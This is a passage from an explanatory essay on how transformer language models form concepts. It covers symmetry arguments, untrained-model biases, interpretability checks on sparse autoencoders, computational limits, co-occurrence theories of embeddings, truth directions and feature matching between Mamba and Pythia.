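Plain gradient descent treats all token rows alike, but developers usually train language models with more complex optimisers such as Adam, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This scaling doesn't depend on which token a row belongs to, so the exchange still works. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) lists Adam among the optimisers that respect permutations if the initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution.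 That result concerns fully connected networks, but the same reasoning covers a transformer's token rows. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) adds that Adam respects only permutations, which is enough here because exchanging rows is a permutation. An optimiser that is itself a trained network might not treat all rows alike. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves a similar symmetry for exchanging neurons and predicts that it breaks down for one such optimiser, VeLO.

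The assumption that both words are single tokens is weaker. Developers fit tokenisers to text too, often by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. "Reason" is common enough to become one token, but "turnip" may stay split into "turn" and "ip", in which case swapping rows can't turn one word into the other. Swapping the words in the text before fitting the tokeniser helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because "turnip" shares letters with "turn" and "reason" with "reasonable".

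A cleaner test applies a simple cipher to the corpus, replacing each letter with another. The pair counts stay the same, so the tokeniser makes the same merges in cipher, apart from ties and hand-written rules such as GPT-2's special treatment of English contractions. Training then produces the same range of models for the enciphered language. The tokeniser treats "reason" and "turnip" differently before the transformer's training starts, but that difference comes from the text.

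Pretrained embeddings break the symmetry between words. If the designers load a table of GloVe vectors, the row for "reason" probably starts close to the row for "cause", and the same table with two words' rows swapped is no longer an equally likely starting point. The same is true of any model that continues training from existing weights. In both cases the model starts with information about the word, but that information came from earlier training on text.

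### An untrained model's favourite token

A single set of random starting weights can still favour a word by chance. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers thousands of texts made of random tokens and recorded the most probable next token for each. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to be predicted, each would be the prediction for about 0.002% of the texts. In an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the prediction for up to 10% of them. But the most common prediction changed with the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. It was always token 23062 with one seed and token 20694 with another, although the researchers kept the embedding and output rows the same. The effect also depends on the design, since in a small LLaMA-style model no token's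 share exceeded 0.09%.

The preference starts in the feed-forward networks. A function that sets negative values to zero gives outputs that are never negative, so even unrelated inputs produce outputs that point partly the same way. For a standard normal input u, the average of max(0, u) is 1/√(2π) and the average of its square is 1/2. The expected cosine between the outputs for two unrelated inputs is therefore

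(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

More layers strengthen this common direction, and the token whose output row lies closest to it tends to become the favourite. In a 12-layer model with only feed-forward networks, Li and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.25 between the final vectors for different texts. The average was about 0.0001 with only attention and 0.46 with both. Attention alone therefore produces no favourite, but it amplifies the one the feed-forward networks produce by averaging away the differences between positions.

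Trained models keep a trace of their starting weights. On random text, their responses still correlated slightly with those of the untrained models they came from, and a statistical test could match each trained model to its untrained version even after training on about 10 billion tokens. The trace differs from seed to seed, so it can't explain why independently trained models would share a concept of reason.

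Position is different, because the first token has a special status with every random seed. Chi and colleagues found that an untrained head's output at position i has only about 1/i of the variance at the first position, because averaging lowers variance. Li and colleagues present evidence that this difference contributes to attention sinks, the tendency of trained models to give the first token a large attention weight regardless of its meaning. Here the architecture does shape what a trained model attends to, but it favours a position in the text rather than a particular word.

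### Same and different

Exchanging two words throughout a text changes neither the positions nor which positions hold the same word, so the relabelling argument does not rule out a built-in sensitivity to position and sameness. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues studied sameness in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023). In their simplest task, a model must output +1 if two symbols match and −1 if they differ. The training examples might be AA, BB, AB and BA, while the test uses symbols that never appeared in training, such as CC and CD.

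The researchers prove that an ordinary fully connected network fails this test however long it trains. Their proof uses relabelling: training treats C and D the same way, so the trained network's output, averaged over random starts, is the same number a for CC and CD. The correct answers are +1 and −1, so the average squared errors are at least (a − 1)² and (a + 1)². For any a, at least one of these is 1 or more.

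A transformer can succeed because attention compares the positions of a text with each other. Let X be a matrix with one row per position, in which a 1 marks the token at that position and every other entry is 0. The product XXᵀ then records which positions match:

- For CC it is [1 1; 1 1].
- For CD it is [1 0; 0 1].

AA gives the same matrix as CC, so a rule learned from this matrix carries over to new symbols. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer can learn such rules even if training changes only its final layer and leaves everything else random. With high probability, its error on a new string is at most

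C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ sets the chance that the bound fails, C is a constant for the task, and ρ measures how varied the symbols are. If no symbol appears in more than one example in a thousand, ρ is at least 1,000. Because of the second term, the training data must contain many different symbols as well as many examples.

Sameness is thus the best candidate for a concept that the architecture contains. The untrained layers already carry information about which tokens match, which meets the weak sense of representation in claim 1, and a trained readout can use it. Sameness also matters for reasoning, because the validity of "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" depends on which letters match, not on what they stand for. But the model still has to learn that matching matters, and standard transformers need a great deal of training data to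 do so. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which makes it easier to compare tokens directly, cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

The researchers also found that the standard design handles a closely related task badly. In the early stage of training that their theorem covers, a transformer with very large embeddings makes no progress at repeating a symbol absent from its training data. Adding one more trainable number per attention head removes this obstacle. Some heads in the trained GPT-2 have weights resembling the first of these modifications, so a model can learn from text some of what its design doesn't supply.

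### Interpretable features in random networks

If untrained transformers contain no word concepts, a method for finding concepts should find little in them. SAEs often fail this check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version kept the trained embeddings. Two others randomised everything. One of these used the models' original starting weights, and the other used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

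To score the SAEs, the researchers sampled 100 features from each and had another language model describe what each feature responded to. That model was then given texts with some tokens marked and had to use the description to identify which marks were correct. Features from trained and random versions scored similarly in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smallest ones. In a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred, scores fell close to chance.

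A random network can produce interpretable features because it still processes each token consistently. If an activation is a weighted sum of features, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, multiplying it by any matrix M gives

Mh = Mb + x₁(MW₁) + x₂(MW₂) + x₃(MW₃) + …

A random linear step changes the directions that make up a word vector but keeps their strengths, so an SAE can learn a feature that responds to the token "reason" even in an untrained network. Real layers also include non-linear steps, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that a random feed-forward network made word vectors somewhat easier to decompose.

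Trained models did differ from random ones in how widely their features responded across tokens. The researchers measured this by entropy, which is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. The standard scores missed this difference because the description of a single-token feature, such as "responds to the word 'reason'", is easy to confirm.

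An SAE feature labelled "reason" is therefore weak evidence of a learned concept, even if its interpretability score is high. The evidence would be stronger if the feature also responded to "why", to "justification" and to arguments that contain neither word, and if versions of the model with random weights had no such feature. By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is much better evidence, because it responds to text in several languages and to pictures, which a detector for one token would not do.

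In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and restricted the SAE instead, requiring each feature direction to stay close to a random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also came within 0.03 of ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts such as sentiment with a single feature, and matched them at editing facts in the model. The scores therefore don't establish that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

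"Close" is a loose condition, though. It allows a cosine as low as 0.8, so a direction can still have a learned component of up to 60% of its length. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variation that one type of SAE explained fell from 85% to 58%, and another type's score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Learned directions therefore do contribute something. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not of SAEs as such.

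### What one pass can compute

The architecture has more influence over how a model can use a concept. At each position, everything the model has computed must fit into one vector, and information from other positions arrives only through attention heads. If a layer has H heads that each return d numbers with p bits of precision, a position can receive at most H × d × p bits from the rest of the text in that layer. GPT-3 has 96 heads of 128 numbers each, so at 16-bit precision the limit is about 200,000 bits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that researchers have used this product to prove limits on multi-layer transformers without relying on unproven assumptions.

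The number of layers imposes another limit. A transformer runs the same number of layers for each new token, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long deduction. Theorists describe such computations with a class of circuits called TC⁰, built from logic gates that include ones checking whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. A longer input may use more gates, but the number of gates in sequence must stay within a fixed limit. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a TC⁰ circuit can approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers extremely closely.

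Deciding whether two stations in a railway network are connected is probably outside TC⁰. One method first finds all pairs of stations one stop apart, then combines these to find pairs two stops apart, then four, then eight. Each round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover about a thousand stops, but no fixed number of rounds covers every network. The claim that all other methods fail too depends on a widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory.

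Some accounts overstate these limits. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists multi-digit addition as a task that constant-depth transformers cannot compute. But constant-depth circuits can add two numbers of any length by working out all the carries in parallel. When a transformer adds badly, the cause may be its training or how its tokeniser splits numbers. The theory concerns what the best possible weights could do as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how a trained model will handle a problem of ordinary size.

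Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, relaxes the depth limit. Within one pass, information can only move up through the layers, so a longer prompt doesn't lengthen the sequence of operations. But each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer and can pass through every layer again. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence, although only a single token passes from the last layer back to the first at each step.

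*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects results on how much this helps, some of which use an idealised form of attention that weights the highest-scoring positions equally. For an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Some beyond TC⁰ (on standard assumptions), but none that need more than quadratic time |
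| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* adds that a transformer can recognise every regular language if its number of steps grows in proportion to n. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading from left to right.

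These results concern reasoning as an activity, the third sense of "reason". If a model must answer at once, the architecture rules out some long chains of dependent steps, whatever concepts the model has. This limits the form of the reasoning, since it applies equally to a model trained on the corpus with "reason" and "turnip" swapped. It does not determine whether the model will treat the lifeboat problem as one of logistics or fairness, though either approach has to fit within the available steps.

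### Access to earlier text

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, while a transformer keeps the keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that this difference limits which problems recurrent networks can solve.

Their simplest example is associative recall, in which a model reads a list of pairs and then has to give the partner of one item. If the list gives each of 20 people a red or blue card, there are 2²⁰ possible lists, or about a million. A recurrent network with 10 bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so many different lists must leave it in the same state. If two such lists give Anna different cards, and the question "Which card does Anna have?" comes after the list, the network gives the same answer for both and is wrong about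 one.

Written reasoning can't recover the lost information, because the network computes each further step from a state that no longer contains it. The difficulty extends to problems that don't look like recall. Wen and colleagues prove that recurrent networks whose memory grows too slowly can't determine from a list of connections whether a graph is a tree (connected and without loops), even with chain of thought. Transformers can do this with chain of thought. In small trained models, the recurrent network's accuracy with chain of thought also fell quickly as the graphs grew.

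The gap closes if the recurrent network can search the earlier text, or if its designers add a single transformer layer at the end. With either change and chain of thought, the network can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. Attention therefore supplies a specific capability, looking back at the text, that designers can add to other architectures.

This capability affects how a model chooses relevant facts, which is one part of framing a problem. If a long report on the ferry ends with a question about fairness, a recurrent network compresses the passenger list before it reads the question, and may have lost the detail that matters. A transformer can still give that detail a large attention weight after reading the question. Whether it does depends on its query and key matrices, which start as random numbers.

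## How does training data form a concept?

An untrained transformer has no information that distinguishes the meaning of "reason" from that of "turnip", so it must learn the difference from text. The simplest evidence of a word's meaning is which other words occur near it. Counting those neighbouring words is enough to produce vectors that reflect meaning, even without attention or layers.

### From counts to vectors

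Suppose a corpus yields 100,000 pairs of a word and a nearby context word, and each word in the table below belongs to 1,000 of them. If words paired up at random, every combination would occur 1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 10 times. These invented counts depart from that:

| | valid | delay | why |
|---|---|---|---|
| reason | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| argument | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| cause | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| turnip | 5 | 10 | 5 |

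Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares each count with chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [n(w, c) × N / (n(w) × n(c))]

Here n(w, c) is the count for the combination, n(w) and n(c) are the totals for the two words, and N is the number of pairs. "Reason" and "why" occur together 40 times, four times as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. A combination that occurs half as often as chance predicts has a PMI of −1.

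Factorising the PMI table means finding a vector for each word and each context word so that their dot products reproduce the entries. Two numbers per vector are enough here:

| | valid (1, 0) | delay (0, 1) | why (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reason (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| argument (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| cause (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| turnip (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The dot product of the vectors for "argument" and "why" is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1. The vector for "reason" is the sum of the vectors for "argument" and "cause", because "reason" appears in both settings in the counts. Other two-number factorisations would change the lengths and angles, but the vector for "reason" would still be the sum of the other two.

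A real table has tens of thousands of rows and no exact factorisation this small. The usual solution is to keep only the table's leading eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of its variation. Word2vec, a widely used method for learning word embeddings, reaches a similar result without building a table. One version trains vectors to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the formula that Levy and Goldberg derived for it in 2014:

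e_i · o_j ≈ PMI(i, j) − log n

where e_i is a word's vector, o_j is a context word's vector and n is the number of random pairs per real one. Their proof assumes at least as many dimensions as words, though *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that later work relaxed this. In practice the two routes give similar results: according to *Low-Rank Approximation of Matrices for PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2019), factorising the PMI table directly produces vectors comparable to word2vec's.

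### Why analogies, circles and hierarchies appear

In the toy table, "reason" equals "argument" plus "cause" only because the counts were chosen that way. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why similar regularities appear in real text. It models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and assumes that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently. Each attribute then multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by one factor if they match on it and by another if they differ.

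Suppose the factors are 1.6 and 0.4. Their logarithms are 0.68 and −1.32, or −0.32 + 1 and −0.32 − 1. Apart from a constant, each attribute therefore adds 1 to the PMI of two words that agree on it and subtracts 1 if they differ. Vectors with one coordinate per attribute reproduce this pattern:

| | Royal | Female |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | −1 |
| queen | 1 | 1 |
| man | −1 | −1 |
| woman | −1 | 1 |

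The step from "king" to "queen" is (0, 2), and so is the step from "man" to "woman". The logarithm matters because it turns a product of attributes into a sum.

If the attributes affect a word's whole range of neighbours, the analogy shouldn't depend on sentences that mention "king" and "queen" together. Korchinski and colleagues tested this by taking co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and setting those for all pairs in a given relation to zero. Accuracy on that relation's analogies fell only slightly. In their model, eight attributes define 256 words, so the co-occurrence table has 65,536 entries. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 of them. Because the researchers altered the data, this is causal evidence that the direct pairings are mostly unnecessary, though only for word embeddings.

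Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use similar reasoning to explain why models arrange the months in a circle. In text, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. Four seasons make a simpler example. Suppose each season has a PMI of 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −2 with the opposite season. If each word has the same vector in both roles, the vectors

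(√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0), (0, −√2)

reproduce the table, and they lie on a circle. Any other exact solution only rotates or reflects it.

Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months, and the months still formed a circle in word embeddings of moderate dimension. Many other words vary with the time of year, and their co-occurrences with each month are enough to place it on the circle. The embedding of "reason" might likewise stay much the same if every sentence containing both "reason" and "argument" were removed, because "reason" would still appear with words like "why" and "valid".

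Hierarchies can arise in the same way. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to co-occur more often. In their fitted curve, the strength of co-occurrence falls by about 71% with each extra step. They prove that this pattern makes the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. Park and colleagues had derived the geometry of hierarchies from what concept vectors should do when a model uses them, but Nava and Wyart show that word statistics could produce approximately the same geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchy.

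For large language models, the results on months and hierarchies are correlational. The predicted shapes match the measured ones, but the match doesn't rule out other causes. Korchinski and colleagues also note that words with several meanings, such as "bank", complicate the theory. "Reason" also has several meanings, and they all share a single row in a co-occurrence table.

### From neighbouring words to the next token

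Language models predict each token from all the preceding text, and they learn from word order as well as from which words occur together. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that these models still learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* examines why next-token prediction would also produce concept directions. In its model, a text determines some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

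The first argument uses the odds between such words. Suppose that whenever a text leaves gender open, the feminine word is half as likely as the masculine one. A model that learns these odds must satisfy

λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = ln ½ ≈ −0.69

λ(x) · (γ(woman) − γ(man)) = ln ½ ≈ −0.69

The two differences between unembedding vectors have the same dot product with the final vector λ(x) of every such text, so they are identical within the space those vectors span. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) supports the premise that training matches the odds. It proves that, for linear models with fixed text vectors, gradient descent selects weights whose score differences equal the log-odds in the data, among tokens that follow a given text there.

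Real odds are rarely so uniform, however. A text about medieval Europe probably favours "king" over "queen" more than it favours "man" over "woman". The second argument therefore concerns texts that settle the concept, so that one of the two words has a probability of zero. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the gap between the scores. If v is the difference between two word vectors, and w₁ and w₀ are the vectors of two texts that call for opposite words, the relevant part of the loss is

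exp(−v · w₁) + exp(v · w₀)

If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (−1, 0), the loss depends only on the first component of v, so training increases that component and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the differences for two pairs of words start at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.4), with a cosine of −0.81. When both first components reach 5, the vectors are (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.4), with a cosine of 0.98. Training has given the two differences nearly the same direction, although they started in mostly opposite directions.

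The proof covers this simplified part of the problem, in which the text vectors are held fixed. In simulations, the researchers trained every vector on data from random networks of three to seven concepts. The word differences for each concept ended up nearly parallel, with an average cosine of at least 0.97. The simulations used tables of vectors instead of a transformer, so concept directions can form without attention. The theory still depends on the softmax, but the data determine which concepts get a direction.

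The evidence from a real model, LLaMA-2, is weaker. The average difference between its representations of the same sentences in French and Spanish aligned better with the French–Spanish direction between single words than with directions for unrelated concepts, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. The researchers suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension, in which case cosines between single directions would understate the match.

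### A direction for truth

Truth is a harder test than gender or the months, because no particular word marks a statement as true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn a truth direction because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the rest of the page.

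To check the premise, the researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair would be false 0.044% of the time, but in pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time. This supports the premise only indirectly, because the labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so a meeting that an article accurately reports never took place can be labelled false.

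The main experiment used artificial data, which let the researchers control how truth was distributed. Each training sequence had a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading reduces a model's average loss on the second attribute by

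H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

A one-layer transformer trained with ρ = 0.99 memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct attribute confidently even in false sequences, where that prediction was usually wrong. After about 7,500 batches, a truth direction appeared abruptly, and at about the same time the model became less confident in its predictions on false sequences.

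The attention head averages what it reads from the first subject and the first attribute, and if they match, their contributions largely cancel. Layer normalisation then rescales each vector to a fixed length. In a simplified case, suppose that fixed length is 1 and the prediction for the second attribute also has length 1. If the first pair matches, nothing else remains in the vector, and the prediction keeps its full length. If the pair doesn't match, a perpendicular remainder of length 2 makes the whole vector √5 long, and rescaling shrinks the prediction to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The softmax turns the resulting smaller scores into a less confident prediction.

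Normalisation also creates the truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without it, no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute in their toy model. In the trained one-layer transformer, probes failed before normalisation and succeeded after it. The linear representation of truth therefore depends on a component of the architecture that itself contains no information about truth.

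The training data also affect whether the truth direction forms. Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed it, and with no false sequences it never appeared. This is causal evidence, because the data changed while the architecture stayed the same. However, in a version of the model with fixed attention, the direction emerged even from true sequences alone. When the attention could learn, training only on true sequences led the model to ignore the earlier pair, so it lacked the information needed to compare the two pairs. False examples may therefore matter partly because they train the model to keep attending to the earlier pair.

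Small transformers with up to nine layers went through the same two stages when trained on simple English sentences. The researchers again paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false. They trained each model on one kind of fact at a time, so the experiment doesn't explain how a truth direction comes to cover many topics.

For a model trained on ordinary text, the experiments could test only whether its behaviour fitted the theory. When two false sentences preceded a factual question, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower than when two true ones did. Steering along the truth direction raised that probability again. This is causal evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, but it doesn't show how LLaMA-3 acquired the direction.

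In these experiments, "true" means whatever the training data most often pair with a subject. If a corpus mostly repeated a myth, the same process would presumably represent the myth as true. A direction for good reasoning might likewise track whatever kind of argument the corpus tends to present as sound.

### How often a model must see a relation

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined how linear structure relates to the frequency of facts in real training data. They studied relations such as a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a single matrix W and vector b that would turn any subject's vector s into the vector o from which the model predicts the answer:

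o ≈ Ws + b

If the relation is linear in this sense, the same W and b should map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They also tested whether an edit based on the map could change the model's answer to a chosen alternative, for example by changing the vector for Miles Davis so that the model said he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the relation's "causality" score.

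They compared these scores with how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training data. This required models with public training data, so they used GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion). For OLMo, they also tested eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training.

In the OLMo models, the correlation between the score and the co-occurrence count was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for the answer. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average count in a relation passed a threshold:

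| Model | Approximate co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

The threshold applied at any stage of training. A relation that passed it early usually had a good linear map early, even while the model was otherwise undertrained. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many examples as the larger one, which suggests that a model's size affects how readily it forms these maps, though three models are too few to establish that.

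A model can also get facts right without such a map. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

Despite the score's name, the link with frequency is correlational. The researchers edited the model but didn't retrain it on data in which facts appeared more or less often. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having more uniform answers. An experimenter could test whether frequency is the cause by adding sentences about stars and constellations to the corpus, retraining the model and checking whether a linear map forms.

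The connection is strong enough that a word's training frequency can be estimated from how well the linear maps work. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo to do this, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of answer words, compared with 42% for predictions based only on GPT-J's confidence and accuracy. But some estimates were far off. For the name of Prince William and Prince Harry's mother, it estimated 5,826 occurrences when the subject was William and 131 when it was Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

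These thresholds don't apply to "reason" or "philosophy". They depend on counting how often a named thing appears with a definite answer, and a philosophical question has no fixed answer word to count.

### Would "reason" be the same concept in another language?

Translating a corpus changes more than enciphering it would, because languages divide meanings differently. German generally uses "Grund" for the reason for a delay and "Vernunft" for the faculty of reason. In a German version of the toy table, the counts for "reason" would be split between two rows, one close to "delay" and the other probably closer to "valid". So the co-occurrence theory predicts that neither German word has quite the same neighbours as "reason".

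On the co-occurrence theory, how much a concept differs between two languages depends on how differently their speakers use the word for it, so abstract words need not differ more than concrete ones. Numbers are abstract, but speakers of most languages use them in similar ways. "Turnip" has no exact German equivalent, since "Rübe" also covers beets. A fair test would compare the neighbours of many translated words, abstract and concrete, in corpora on the same subjects. Otherwise a difference between "reason" and "Vernunft" might only reflect an English corpus full of news and a German one full of philosophy.

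A multilingual model could also carry one language's distinctions into another. The French–Spanish direction in LLaMA-2 suggests that a model can represent a text's language partly separately from its meaning. It could then use one representation of a concept for several languages, but the direction can't show whether that representation is closer to English than to French or Spanish.

If English dominates the training data, the shared representation might follow the English word "reason". The model might then treat "Grund" and "Vernunft" as more alike than a model trained only on German would. A researcher could apply the unembedding matrix to the middle layers while the model translates from German to French, and check whether English words score highly. High scores would be only correlational evidence that the model translates through English, since it might not use those words to produce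 the French. Training the same architecture on mostly German text would test whether the language mix is the cause. If the shared representation then separated the two senses of "reason" more sharply, the difference would come from the mix of languages in the data.

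## Do different architectures and training runs learn the same concepts?

If a concept comes from the statistics of text, a model without attention should learn much the same concept from the same text. Such a model should lack the concept, or learn a different one, if the concept comes from attention. Researchers can test this with Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads. Like the recurrent networks described earlier, Mamba reads text in order and compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size.

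### Comparing models that share no coordinates

To compare directions in two models, researchers run both models on the same text and compare their responses. They can't compare the directions component by component, because the first component of a vector in one model doesn't correspond to the first component in another, and the vectors may have different numbers of components.

Feature matching does this for one feature at a time. Suppose we record the strengths of one SAE feature from a transformer and two from Mamba on four tokens:

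| Token | Transformer feature | Mamba feature 1 | Mamba feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| why | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| because | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| turnip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| therefore | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation between two features u and v, with averages ū and v̄ and standard deviations σ, is

ρ(u, v) = average of (u − ū)(v − v̄) / (σ_u σ_v)

The match score of a transformer feature i is its highest correlation with any Mamba feature j:

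match(i) = max_j ρ(i, j)

Mamba feature 1 is twice as strong as the transformer feature, but their correlation is 1 because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Mamba feature 2 responds only to "why" but has a correlation of 0.82, so a feature for a family of words can score fairly high when paired with a feature for just one of them. The score also doesn't measure how features are arranged relative to one another or what each model does with them. Because the score is a maximum, a larger dictionary tends to raise it by adding candidates.

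Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole representations instead. For each model, we subtract the average activation from the activation on each of n texts, then take the dot product of every pair. This gives an n × n table K for each model, however many components its vectors have. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

Suppose the texts are two puzzles and a recall question. Model A's centred activations are 1, 1 and −2, so it groups the puzzles together. Model B's are 2, −1 and −1, so it groups the second puzzle with the recall question. Multiplying matching entries of the two models' similarity tables and summing the products gives 9. The squared entries of each table sum to 36, so CKA is 9/36 = 0.25. If B grouped the texts as A does, CKA would be 1, even if B's activations were rotated or rescaled.

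CKA therefore doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it combines all concepts into one number. Two models could score highly and still differ on a concept that affects few of the texts, such as philosophy. Models that group texts differently can still score above 0, as the example shows.

### Features and circuits in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, matched features between Mamba and Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. Both models use the same tokeniser and learned from the same text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of each model, then recorded the features' activations on a million tokens. They also matched features between Pythia and a second Pythia model with a different random seed, and between two sets of SAEs trained on a single Pythia model.

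| Comparison | Average match score |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Replacing attention with Mamba's mechanism lowered the average match between features by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was almost exactly as good as the match in the second Pythia model. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature halfway through Pythia usually matched one about halfway through Mamba.

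The best matches, with correlations near 1, were mostly simple features that responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Features for more complex patterns usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, so the average is a poor guide to how well a concept like "reason" would match. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so their lower scores don't show that attention in particular makes a difference.

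Some of the 0.74 may reflect the shared tokeniser rather than anything the models learned. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can learn single-token features even in untrained networks, so two untrained models with the same tokeniser might share many features. None of Wang and colleagues' four main comparisons used untrained models, which would have tested this.

Their study of circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation, provides causal evidence of a shared method. If a text mentions "Bertrand Russell" and later "Bertrand", a model should predict "Russell" again. In transformers, one attention head records at "Russell" that the previous token was "Bertrand". At the second "Bertrand", another head attends to the position with that record and copies "Russell" from it.

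To find the corresponding circuit in Mamba, Wang and colleagues replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from an altered text. The score of the correct token fell most when they replaced the memory in layer 17. A component that mixes neighbouring positions combines the two names, and layer 17 stores the result, which the model retrieves at later tokens. Mamba thus links each token to the one before it and looks up the link later, as a transformer does. Unlike a transformer, Mamba stores the pair one token late, at the token after "Russell", and the researchers don't know why.

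### A claim of 99.98% alignment

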